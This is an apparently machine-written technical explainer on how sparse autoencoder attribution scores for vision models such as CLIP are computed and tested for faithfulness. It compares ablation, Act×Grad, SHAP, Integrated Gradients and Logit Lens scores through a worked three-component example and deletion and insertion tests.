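# Testing whether sparse autoencoder attributions show what drives a vision model's prediction

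## Background: components, attribution scores and faithfulness

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few learned parts. Researchers call these parts latents, features or concepts, but "component" is more neutral because it leaves open whether a part means anything to a person. An attribution method then gives each component a number, its attribution score, for how much it contributed to one output of the larger network, such as an image classifier's score for "St Bernard" on one photograph.

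People want attribution scores because classifiers sometimes get the right answer from the wrong evidence. A network may recognise a dog breed partly by the lawn the dogs tend to stand on, and ranking its components by score could expose that. But the ranking is only useful if it matches what drives the network's prediction, and it can look sensible even when it doesn't.

### Activation vectors and the SAE sum

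An image classifier works in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. The numbers a layer produces for an image form its activation vector, written x. Most of the recent work concerns vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches. These models carry one activation vector per patch, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* describes (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025). Many carry an additional vector, the class token, which represents the whole image.

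Single entries of x are hard to interpret, because the same entry can be large for several unrelated kinds of image content. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a network represents more features than its vectors have entries, so it stores each feature as a direction in the space of vectors. An SAE is an attempt to find those directions. In the notation of Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, it writes

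x = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ + b + ε

Here vⱼ is the direction of component j, which is the same for every image. The activation aⱼ is the amount of that direction in this image's vector, and b is a constant offset. The reconstruction error ε is defined as whatever the rest of the sum leaves out, so the equation always holds exactly. The SAE's encoder computes the activations from x, and its decoder holds the directions and adds them up, each multiplied by its activation.

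An SAE usually has many more directions than x has entries, so there are endless ways to combine them and land on x. The SAE has to settle on one that uses few directions at a time. The older way of getting there is a penalty. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction (everything in the sum except ε) and λ sets the price of activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out a side effect. The penalty charges for the size of an activation as well as for its presence, so training shrinks all positive activations towards zero. Some of what a component really carries can then end up in ε, where no component gets credit for it.

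The TopK rule replaces the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises only the reconstruction error. Makhzani and Frey proposed the rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) and tested it on small image datasets. Gao and colleagues applied it to language models, where it gave better reconstructions than the penalty at the same sparsity. The CLIP experiments of Dreyer and colleagues use 30,000 components with k = 64, so at least 29,936 activations are already zero on any given image. Setting these to zero changes nothing, so at most 64 components can have contributed, if contribution means the effect of removal.

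CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and texts. One half turns an image into a vector, the image embedding, and the other half turns a text into a vector of the same length, the text embedding. The output for an image and a text is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. To compute it, one divides each vector by its length, multiplies the two entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a better match. To classify an image, one embeds every class name and picks the name with the highest similarity to the image. Dreyer and colleagues place their SAE on the class token after the last transformer block, where only a normalisation step and one matrix multiplication remain to produce the image embedding. The output they use when scoring a component is the similarity between one image and one text.

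### Active is not the same as influential

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) uses a photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn to distinguish describing an activation vector from explaining a prediction. A grass component may be strongly active, and the SAE may need it to reconstruct x, even though the network would recognise the breed just as well without it.

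Suppose the similarity to "St Bernard" is 0.30, the grass component has activation 9, and a component for heavy muzzles has activation 3. Setting the grass component to zero lowers the similarity to 0.29, while setting the muzzle component to zero lowers it to 0.22. The muzzle component therefore has the larger effect despite its smaller activation. This can happen because the output depends on some directions in x and hardly at all on others, so a component with a large activation may have little effect. The activations also don't depend on the text. If we compare the same photograph with "a lawn", every aⱼ stays the same, though the grass component now probably matters a great deal.

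What a component responds to, how active it is on a given image, and how much it affected the output are three separate questions. Researchers commonly answer the first by collecting the patches where the component is most active and looking for what they share, but this can be misleading. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, argue that a vision transformer mixes information across the whole image, so the active patch may not contain what activated the component. One of their CLIP components looked like an open-mouth detector but also needed eyes and a nose. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, found that the images that activate a unit most are not always those where the network uses it most.

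Measurements also show a gap between how active a component is and how much it affects the output. When Dreyer and colleagues removed components in order of activation, the first step gave odd results in the two largest CLIP models. They took this as a sign that some highly active components may contribute nothing to the output or work against it. The clearest results come from a language model. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) zeroed ten components and retested the model on questions it had answered correctly. The model still gave the exact answer to 91.8% of the questions when the ten were those with the highest average activation, but to 51.2% when they were those with the highest activation times gradient, which estimates each component's effect on the output.

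In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for a similar gap in CLIP, where the components that matter for reconstruction need not be the ones that matter for the task. Amplifying all active components raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 64.0% to 68.1%. A selective version that used similar labelled images reached 85.4%. They may well be right, but their evidence is harder to interpret because a baseline they list as CLIP steering reached 84.1% with the same labels, so most of the improvement could come from the labels.

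### What faithfulness means

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produces the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers should stop conflating the two. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, because a sensible-looking highlight would signal that the answer is correct. But the highlights would not reflect how the model reached its answer. A list of components can also be plausible without being faithful. A list that ranks "muzzle" above "grass" for a St Bernard would look reasonable even if the network had relied on the grass.

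Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation only approximates the model, so someone who looks hard enough can always find an input where the explanation doesn't match what the model does.

Components that are easy to name do not make an explanation faithful either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on untrained language models with random weights. In many settings, the components scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also studied language models, but tied parts of the SAE itself to random values. These SAEs still got an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

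It is unclear what interpretability scores measure in vision models. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) built an automated score that measures how well a language model can predict a component's activations from a description written by a language model. The established measures of SAE interpretability correlated neither with this score nor with one another. Even if nobody can describe a component, its attribution score is faithful if removing the component changes the output by the amount that the score predicts.

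Low reconstruction error does not establish faithfulness, because a sum close to x should contain whatever the network uses but may divide it into the wrong components. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial vectors of 100 numbers, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as happens in real networks, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited components and k = 1, which could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate component for every vector but would reveal no structure.

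The part of the activation that the SAE leaves out, ε, can also matter. Gao and colleagues replaced an activation vector inside GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-component SAE. The reconstruction scored 98.2% on a common measure of fidelity, but with it the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. In vision, Chatzoudis and colleagues found that a similar replacement lowered one CLIP model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. An attribution method that assigns credit only to components doesn't measure the effect of ε.

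### One image or many

A local, or instance-wise, score is computed for one image. A global score is the average of local scores over a reference set, such as 50 photographs of the same class. (Achtibat and colleagues use "global" more loosely, for any method that shows what a network has learned to detect in general.) The two scores can differ greatly. A component that raises the St Bernard score on half of the images and lowers it by the same amount on the other half has a global score of zero, even though it affects the St Bernard score on every image.

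Fel and colleagues give a real example, using components from an older factorisation method instead of an SAE. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important component on 90% of the images. On some others, the most important component was a pile of round, yellow objects, and the network was right on only 40% of those images. Understanding such a mistake requires the local score, because the class average mostly reflects the peel. The reference set also matters, since Dreyer and colleagues found that averages over random images were a much worse guide to a class than averages over its own images.

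### Why there is no list of true contributions

Attribution scores cannot be checked against the true contributions, because nobody has a list of those. People cannot supply one by judgement because, as Jacovi and Goldberg write, "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Annotations of what matters in an image do not help much, because they record what ought to matter, and an explanation also has to cover the predictions that the model gets wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, explains that researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they usually rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

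Every weight and activation in a network can be inspected, but that does not determine how much credit each component deserves for a prediction. Suppose that a muzzle component and a coat-pattern component are each enough, alone, to keep the St Bernard score high. Removing either one has no effect, but removing both makes the score collapse. Even full knowledge of the computation does not settle whether each component deserves half the credit or none.

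Researchers can intervene on a component by changing its activation, usually to zero, then running the rest of the network and recording the change in output, which is the component's ablation effect. Stevens and colleagues add the original ε back in after the edit so that only the intended change reaches the later layers. They insist on intervention because a correlation between a component and a visible property cannot show that the property drives the decision.

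*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful, relative to a stated family of interventions, if they predict the observed effects within a stated tolerance and if training has prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions create. The last requirement is hard for the SAEs described here to meet, because researchers normally fit them to a finished network that was never trained with components missing.

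The alternative is to construct a case in which the researcher sets the correct answer beforehand, as Korznikov and colleagues did with their 3,200 directions. The researcher then knows the answer for certain, but only for an artificial system. Their experiment also tested only the components, not attribution scores.

Even with interventions, the choice of test can change which explanation ranks higher. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. The paper studies input features, but two of its criteria closely resemble the deletion and insertion tests on components. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the parts included in the explanation are removed, and sufficiency measures how well the output holds up when only those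 parts are kept. In the example with the two redundant cues, an explanation that includes only the muzzle does very well on sufficiency, because the muzzle alone keeps the output high, but fails completely on comprehensiveness, because the coat pattern still keeps the output high after the muzzle is removed.

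## How a component's score is computed

The most direct score for a component is its ablation effect, which is how far the output y falls when one sets the component's activation to zero and keeps the rest of the SAE sum, including ε:

Rⱼ = y − y(with aⱼ = 0)

A positive score means the component raised the output, and a negative score means it lowered the output. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, including *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a study of language models, so the sign's meaning can differ between papers.

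Ablation requires a separate run of the layers after the SAE for each component. In the CLIP set-up of Dreyer and colleagues this takes little compute, because at most 64 components are active and only a normalisation and a matrix multiplication follow the SAE. But with an SAE early in a network, 256 patches and 64 active components per patch, one image would take 16,384 runs of most of the network. A gradient-based estimate avoids most of that computation. Other scores divide credit differently, for example by giving credit to two components that can substitute for each other, when ablation would score both at zero.

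A small example helps to compare them. Suppose that x has three components, whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1, with activations 1, 2 and 2. There is no offset, no reconstruction error and no normalisation layer. The output is the cosine similarity between x and a text vector t = (0.8, 0.6, 0), which also has length 1. The length of x is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so

y = (0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 2) / 3 = 0.667

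Without the first component, x becomes (0, 2, 2), with length 2.828, and the output falls to 1.2 / 2.828 = 0.424. The ablation effect is therefore 0.242. The same calculation gives 0.309 for the second component and −0.228 for the third. The third component is orthogonal to the text vector and turns the image vector away from it, so removing that component raises the output to 0.894.

### Activation times gradient

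The gradient ∂y/∂aⱼ is the rate at which the output changes when aⱼ changes slightly. One backward pass, the procedure that also trains networks, computes it for every component at once. Multiplying it by the activation gives the score that Dreyer and colleagues call Act×Grad:

Rⱼ ≈ aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ

The score is a first-order estimate of the ablation effect. It uses the slope at the current activation and assumes this slope stays constant as the activation falls to zero.

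The idea comes from work on language models, where researchers often compare two prompts that differ in one detail, such as a name. In activation patching, they copy one activation from the first prompt's run into the second's and measure the change in output. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda instead estimated this change by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of every activation in the model. Nanda put the speed-up at about 30,000 times for patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that a method based on this estimate beat existing ways of finding which parts of a language model perform a task. A photograph usually has no counterpart that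 differs in only one detail, so the replacement value for an image is normally zero. Marks and colleagues also use zero when they have a single input.

In the example, the gradient is (tⱼ − y·aⱼ/‖x‖) / ‖x‖, and Act×Grad gives 0.193, 0.104 and −0.296. The first two components have swapped places because the slope for the second is 0.268 at zero activation but only 0.052 at its actual activation of 2. Most of its effect came from the early part of that range, but the gradient measures the slope only at the end.

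In the extreme case, the slope at the end is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that the estimate can miss important parts of language models when attention has saturated in this way or when positive and negative effects nearly cancel.

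How large the error is depends on how much the slope changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write it as a curvature term plus a remainder. For a single activation set to zero, this becomes

Rⱼ = aⱼ·y′ − ½·aⱼ²·y″ + remainder

where y′ and y″ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to aⱼ. Adding the curvature term in the example gives 0.247, 0.232 and −0.346. The first score is now almost right, the second is still too low, and the third is further off than before. Removing a component is a big step for a vector with only three of them, and the remainder grows with the cube of the step.

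Zhang and Wang found the same problem in language models. They measured the error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On a task about names, the correction lowered the error in GPT-2 from 18.1% to 12.0%, but raised it in Pythia-410M from 22.3% to 47.5%. Splitting the step into five smaller ones reduced the error to 3.0% in GPT-2 and 18.0% in Pythia-410M. The correction may not save computation, however, because by their count correcting one head takes at least two backward passes, while measuring its effect exactly takes one forward pass.

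The plain estimate can be very accurate for small steps. Zhang and Wang also scored about 2,500 SAE components at each of two layers of GPT-2, and the estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.9996 or higher. They swapped a name in the prompt, which probably changes each component only slightly relative to the whole vector. Nanda likewise found the estimate good for the outputs of single heads but bad for whole activation vectors. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most SAE components but too low in the earliest layers.

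A remedy that takes less computation is to measure a few components exactly and use them to correct the estimates for the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that in GPT-2 four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and that errors on one prompt tended to have the same sign, as they do in the example, where all three estimates are too low. Their method measures a small sample of components, adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate, and uses the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. On the language model Gemma-2-9B, this gave 17–26% less error than using all the measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

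### Integrated Gradients, SHAP and Sobol indices

Integrated Gradients deals with the changing slope by averaging it. Sundararajan and colleagues choose a baseline a′, such as all zeros, and move in a straight line from there to the actual activations a:

Rⱼ = (aⱼ − a′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂aⱼ (at a′ + α(a − a′)) dα

For the function that goes flat, this gives x the full credit of 1. The scores also add up to the difference between the outputs at a and a′, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over steps approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues used 20 to 300 gradient calls. Marks and colleagues and Dreyer and colleagues used 10, which takes about ten times as much compute as Act×Grad.

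The score depends on whether the components move one at a time or together. If only aⱼ moves, the integral equals the ablation effect, but every component needs its own series of steps. Zhang and Wang estimate that doing this for each attention head takes about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion parameters or more. If all the components move together, one series of steps covers them all, but the result is no longer the ablation effect. Moving them together also doesn't fix the swap in the example, because shrinking the whole vector leaves its direction unchanged. The gradient at every step is then a multiple of the final gradient, so the scores are proportional to Act×Grad. In CLIP the result can differ if the offset and the reconstruction error stay fixed while the components shrink, because the vector then changes direction.

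SHAP starts from a different question, which is how to divide the output fairly when a component's effect depends on which others are present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the answer from game theory. One adds the components one by one, records how much the output changes when component j arrives, and averages over all possible orders. With M components this average, the Shapley value, is

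Rⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ y(S and j) − y(S) ]

where S runs over every set of components without j, |S| is the number of components in S, and y(S) is the output when only those in S are present. In the example, the first component raises the output by 0.8 if it arrives first but by only 0.242 if it arrives last. If an empty vector counts as an output of zero, the Shapley values are 0.456, 0.389 and −0.179, which add up to 0.667. The first component is ahead of the second, as with Act×Grad and unlike with ablation. So the swap is an error only if the ablation effect is what one wants to know.

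Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the output, an absent component gets zero, and a component's score never falls when the model changes so that the component contributes more. But two methods can both meet sensible conditions and still disagree. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value gives half to each. They call a preference for either method "somewhat subjective".

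The exact calculation is infeasible for most SAEs, since 64 active components have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets. Researchers therefore sample some of the orders in which components can be added, or use Deep SHAP, a faster version that treats the inputs as independent and the network as linear. Sundararajan and colleagues note that some subsets may produce inputs very different from the network's training data. SHAP also normally replaces an absent component with values from reference data instead of zero, so a component that is inactive on an image can still get a score because its activation is lower than usual.

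It is also important to check which output the scores explain. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, computed SHAP scores for SAE components in GPT-2, but the output was that of a probe, a small classifier that they had trained on the components to recognise positive film reviews. Those scores describe the probe, which may use components that GPT-2 itself does not. (When the probe was linear, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient score gave identical results.)

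Sobol indices measure how much a component contributes to variation in the output. Fel and colleagues describe how to apply them to components. One multiplies each activation by its own random number mⱼ between 0 and 1, runs the later layers, and repeats this many times:

Rⱼ = E[ Var(y, with only mⱼ varying) ] / Var(y, with every m varying)

The numerator is the variance that remains in the output, on average, once every random number except component j's is fixed. It includes every interaction that involves component j, so two components that matter only in combination both score above zero. Because a variance has no sign, a component that lowers the output can score as high as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues run the later layers on the reconstruction alone, which leaves out ε, while Marks and colleagues keep ε and score it separately.

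### Scores that need no gradient

The simplest score is the size of the component's term in the sum, aⱼ‖vⱼ‖, which Dreyer and colleagues list as "Energy". Their directions have length 1, so the score equals the activation. It requires no computation beyond running the SAE, but it is the same for every text and is never negative when the activation is positive.

Logit Lens does the opposite and uses the text but not the activation. One passes the direction vⱼ alone through the final layers, as if it were the whole activation vector, and compares the result, pⱼ, with the text embedding:

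LogitLensⱼ(t) = cos(pⱼ, t)

The score takes one small calculation for each pair of component and text, and the same score applies to every image. It therefore cannot show whether the component was active on a particular image, or what else was present. Multiplying the score by the component's activation on that image accounts for whether the component was active, but not for what else was present.

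| Score | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | 0.242 | 0.309 | −0.228 | 0.324 |
| Act×Grad | 0.193 | 0.104 | −0.296 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.456 | 0.389 | −0.179 | 0.667 |
| Activation × Logit Lens | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | – |
| Logit Lens | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | – |
| Energy | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |

In this example, activation times Logit Lens gives the same order as the ablation effects, and Act×Grad does not. One made-up vector is little evidence of how often that happens in a real model. The table does show that the third component lowers the output, which the product misses.

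### What Act×Grad measures in CLIP

Dreyer and colleagues derived a formula that connects Act×Grad to Logit Lens for an SAE placed after CLIP's last transformer block. After that block, LayerNorm and then a matrix multiplication turn the activation vector x into the image embedding z. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries from each entry, divides by the length of the result, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a learned bias. The derivation assumes that this bias is small enough to ignore.

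Write x̄ and v̄ⱼ for x and vⱼ after subtracting the average of their entries. Without the bias, everything except the division by length is linear, so the embedding is a weighted sum of what each component would produce alone:

z = (1/‖x̄‖) · Σᵢ aᵢ‖v̄ᵢ‖pᵢ

The sum includes the offset b and the error ε as two extra components whose activation is always 1.

The output is the cosine similarity between z and t, which doesn't depend on the length of z. One can therefore drop the factor 1/‖x̄‖ and work with q = Σᵢ aᵢ‖v̄ᵢ‖pᵢ, which points the same way. (Dreyer and colleagues keep the factor, differentiate it too, and find that the extra terms cancel.) When aⱼ grows by a small amount, q grows by that amount times ‖v̄ⱼ‖pⱼ. This changes both the overlap with the text and the length of q, and the quotient rule gives one term for each:

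∂y/∂aⱼ = ‖v̄ⱼ‖ · [ pⱼ·t / (‖q‖‖t‖) − y · pⱼ·q / ‖q‖² ]

The last step is to multiply by aⱼ, replace ‖q‖ with ‖x̄‖‖z‖, and write the products as cosines:

aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ = aⱼ · (‖v̄ⱼ‖/‖x̄‖) · (‖pⱼ‖/‖z‖) · [ LogitLensⱼ(t) − y · cos(pⱼ, z) ]

The factors before the bracket measure the component's size relative to the whole vector. The bracket contains the Logit Lens score minus a correction, which is the current output times the component's overlap with the whole embedding. For the second component in the example, the size factor is 2/3, the Logit Lens score is 0.6 and the correction is 0.667 × 0.667 = 0.444. The component's score is therefore 2/3 × (0.6 − 0.444) = 0.104, as before.

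The correction is there because a component has to match the text well enough to make up for the length it adds to the embedding. A component with a positive Logit Lens score can therefore get a negative Act×Grad score if much of the embedding already points in its direction and the output is already high. Dreyer and colleagues see the correction as capturing interactions between components, and suggest that this may be why activation times Logit Lens often did worse than Act×Grad in their insertion tests.

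The correction can also hide a component that matters. If an embedding consisted of a single component, that component's Logit Lens score would equal y and its overlap with the embedding would be 1, so the bracket would be zero. Act×Grad would give the component no credit, because making it slightly larger or smaller would not change y. This is the same flat slope that Sundararajan and colleagues describe. It suggests that Act×Grad is least reliable when one or two components dominate the embedding.

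If the LayerNorm bias is not small, the formula is only approximate. The score itself is unaffected, since a backward pass through the real model accounts for the bias.

### Why the scores sum to zero

The three Act×Grad scores in the example add up to exactly zero because the uncorrected scores and the corrections subtracted from them have the same total. The uncorrected scores are 0.267, 0.400 and 0, and the corrections are 0.074, 0.296 and 0.296. Each set adds up to the output, 0.667. The same happens in CLIP, where the uncorrected terms and the corrections each always sum to y.

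A more general reason is that making every activation 1% larger lengthens the vector without changing its direction, so the cosine stays the same. The sum of the Act×Grad scores is the first-order estimate of the change in the cosine, so it has to be zero. In CLIP, LayerNorm already removes the length of x before the cosine does, so the result holds even when the LayerNorm bias is large. Nanda found the same property in language models, where linear estimates worked badly for patching whole activation vectors near the final layer, even though this should have been an easy case. They failed because the gradient of LayerNorm along the vector itself is zero.

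In a real SAE, the zero total includes the scores of the bias b and the reconstruction error ε. The component scores alone therefore add up to minus the sum of those two scores, which is usually not zero. Whether the full total is zero also depends on the SAE's layer. In earlier layers, a transformer block adds its output to its input vector, so the vector's length can affect what follows and the total may not be zero.

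Act×Grad scores can therefore rank components and estimate what a small change to each would do, but they are not shares of the output. The first component's score of 0.193 is 29% of the output of 0.667, but the percentages for all three components add up to 0%. Computing shares requires a method whose scores add up to the output, such as SHAP, and a decision about what the output would be with every component removed. For a cosine, that decision is arbitrary because a vector of zeros has no direction.

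## Deletion and insertion tests on components

In the worked example, ablation ranks the second component highest, Act×Grad ranks the first highest, and Energy gives the third, which lowers the output, the same rank as the second. A deletion test compares such rankings by removing components in each ranking's order and recording how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts with every component removed and restores them in the same order.

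Researchers first ran both tests on image pixels. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) ran an early version on components from a factorisation method. They recorded the class logit, the network's raw score for a class before it becomes a probability. They used the test to compare Sobol indices with a score based on the gradient alone, and took steeper curves to mean a better ranking. Fel and colleagues later named the two tests C-Deletion and C-Insertion.

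### The procedure

To run a deletion test with up to K removals per image:

1. Compute an attribution score for each component that is active on the image.
2. Rank these components from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Record the output with all components in place, y₀.
4. Set the activation of the top-ranked component to the replacement value, which is usually zero.
5. Run the SAE's decoder again with the changed activation.
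6. Run the rest of the network on the resulting vector and record the output, y₁.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with the next component, keeping the earlier ones removed, until K are gone.
8. Average the recorded outputs: AUC = (y₀ + y₁ + … + y_K) / (K + 1).
9. Average the AUC over many images, and compare it with the AUC for a random order of the active components.

AUC is the area under the curve of output against the number of components removed. In a deletion test, a low AUC is good because it means the output fell early.

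Dreyer and colleagues ran the test on 5,000 photographs, 50 from each of 100 ImageNet classes, with K = 10. Their output was the similarity between the photograph and its class name. They also computed the AUC on nine equal subsets of the photographs, which shows how much it varies with the choice of images but not with the choice of SAE. A second SAE trained on the same data from a different random seed can have different components. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a separate test of whether removing a component has the same effect as removing its closest match in the other SAE.

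The random order in step 9 should include only active components. In a CLIP SAE with 30,000 components and at most 64 active, ten draws from the full list would include an active component only about 2% of the time. The output would almost never change, and nearly any ranking would look good by comparison.

If the SAE runs on every patch of the image, the same component can be active in many places. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* removes a component by subtracting its contribution from every patch and leaving the rest of each vector unchanged. Treating each pair of patch and component as a separate item instead would also show where in the image a component mattered, but it would make the ranking far longer.

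An insertion test starts with all activations set to zero and restores their original values one by one, starting with the highest score. A high AUC is good. Fel and colleagues once describe the order as "increasing" importance, but their proofs sort the components from most to least important. In *SCoCCA* (2026), "insertion" instead means moving one concept's activation into another concept's place, which edits an image's representation and doesn't test a ranking.

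Both tests can use global scores, removing or restoring components in the same order on every image. This tests whether the average ranking holds for individual images. It can waste steps, because a component that is important on average may be inactive on a given image. Dreyer and colleagues computed their class averages on the same 50 photographs they tested. A stricter version would test on separate photographs, much as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* sets aside 500 images for scoring.

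### What the two tests measure

A deletion test measures whether the top components are necessary, since it removes them while the others are still present. An insertion test measures whether they are sufficient, since they have to produce the output without the others. The three-component example shows how the answers can differ. Its output for every possible set of remaining components is:

| Components present | Output |
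|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.667 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.424 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.358 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.894 |
| 1 only | 0.800 |
| 2 only | 0.600 |
| 3 only | 0 |

The cosine is undefined once all three components are removed, so the deletion curve stops after two removals. Act×Grad ranks the components in the order (1, 2, 3), which gives outputs of 0.667, 0.424 and 0, averaging 0.364. The ablation effects rank them in the order (2, 1, 3), which gives 0.667, 0.358 and 0, averaging 0.341. The average over all six orders is 0.564, so both rankings do much better than chance, and the ablation effects do slightly better than Act×Grad.

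The insertion test reverses this result. After one, two and three insertions, the order (1, 2, 3) gives 0.800, 0.894 and 0.667, an average of 0.787. The order (2, 1, 3) gives 0.600, 0.894 and 0.667, an average of 0.720. The second component is more necessary because it has twice the activation of the first, so removing it lowers the cosine more while the third component is still pulling the vector away from the text. The first component is more sufficient because its direction is closer to the text. When a component is alone, its activation makes no difference because the cosine doesn't depend on length. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that in CLIP, too, alignment with the text matters more than activation strength in the early insertion steps.

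Ranking by activation alone does badly on both tests. Energy gives the second and third components the same score, so either could be removed first. If the third is removed first, the output rises to 0.894 and the deletion AUC is 0.787, much worse than chance.

Inserting components in the order (1, 2, 3) produces the same sets as deleting them in the order (3, 2, 1), but in reverse. A complete insertion test is therefore a deletion test that removes the least important components first. But if both tests stop after ten steps on an image with 64 active components, the deletion test examines only sets with at least 54 components, and the insertion test examines only sets with at most ten.

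Results on real networks can differ between the tests as well, though the reason isn't always the components. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, tested a factorisation method on image classifiers and recorded accuracy. They defined their deletion score so that high is good:

C-Del = (1/(r + 1)) · Σₖ (Accuracy₀ − Accuracyₖ)

where r is the number of components, 25 in their experiments, and k runs from 1 to r. With one network, the insertion score was 0.97 both on ImageNet and on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces. The deletion score was 0.89 on ImageNet but only 0.64 on CelebA. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that the CelebA network, which chose between only four classes, may rely on fewer features, so that a few components suffice to restore accuracy but removing them doesn't fully disrupt it.

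A simpler explanation could account for much of the gap. Once every component is gone, the network receives the same vector for every image and always picks the same class. With four equally common classes, it would still be right a quarter of the time. If accuracy fell to that level at the first removal and stayed there, C-Del would be 0.72. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the final accuracy would be roughly zero, and the same calculation using zero gives 0.96. The two scores are 88% and 93% of these values, which is not a large difference.

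### C-μFidelity

Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the scores. Act×Grad and the Shapley values give the first component 0.193 and 0.456, but they rank the components in the same order and so get the same AUC. C-μFidelity, which Fel and colleagues also adapted from work on pixels, uses the scores themselves. One draws many random sets S, each with m components, and computes

C-μFidelity = corr( Σ Rⱼ over j in S , y − y(with every component in S set to zero) )

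where corr is the Pearson correlation over the sets. It is 1 if the summed scores and the changes in output lie exactly on a rising straight line. The random sets also test components in the middle and at the bottom of the ranking, which a short deletion test never reaches.

With three components there are only three sets of each size, so one can use them all:

| Score | Order | Deletion AUC (low is good) | Insertion AUC (high is good) | C-μFidelity, m = 1 | C-μFidelity, m = 2 |
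|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | 2, 1, 3 | 0.341 | 0.720 | 1.000 | 0.937 |
| Activation × Logit Lens | 2, 1, 3 | 0.341 | 0.720 | 0.976 | 0.839 |
| Act×Grad | 1, 2, 3 | 0.364 | 0.787 | 0.960 | 0.997 |
| Shapley value | 1, 2, 3 | 0.364 | 0.787 | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Logit Lens | 1, 2, 3 | 0.364 | 0.787 | 0.937 | 1.000 |
| Energy (average of both tie-breaks) | 2 and 3 tied, then 1 | 0.698 | 0.464 | −0.398 | −0.693 |
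| Random order | – | 0.564 | 0.564 | – | – |

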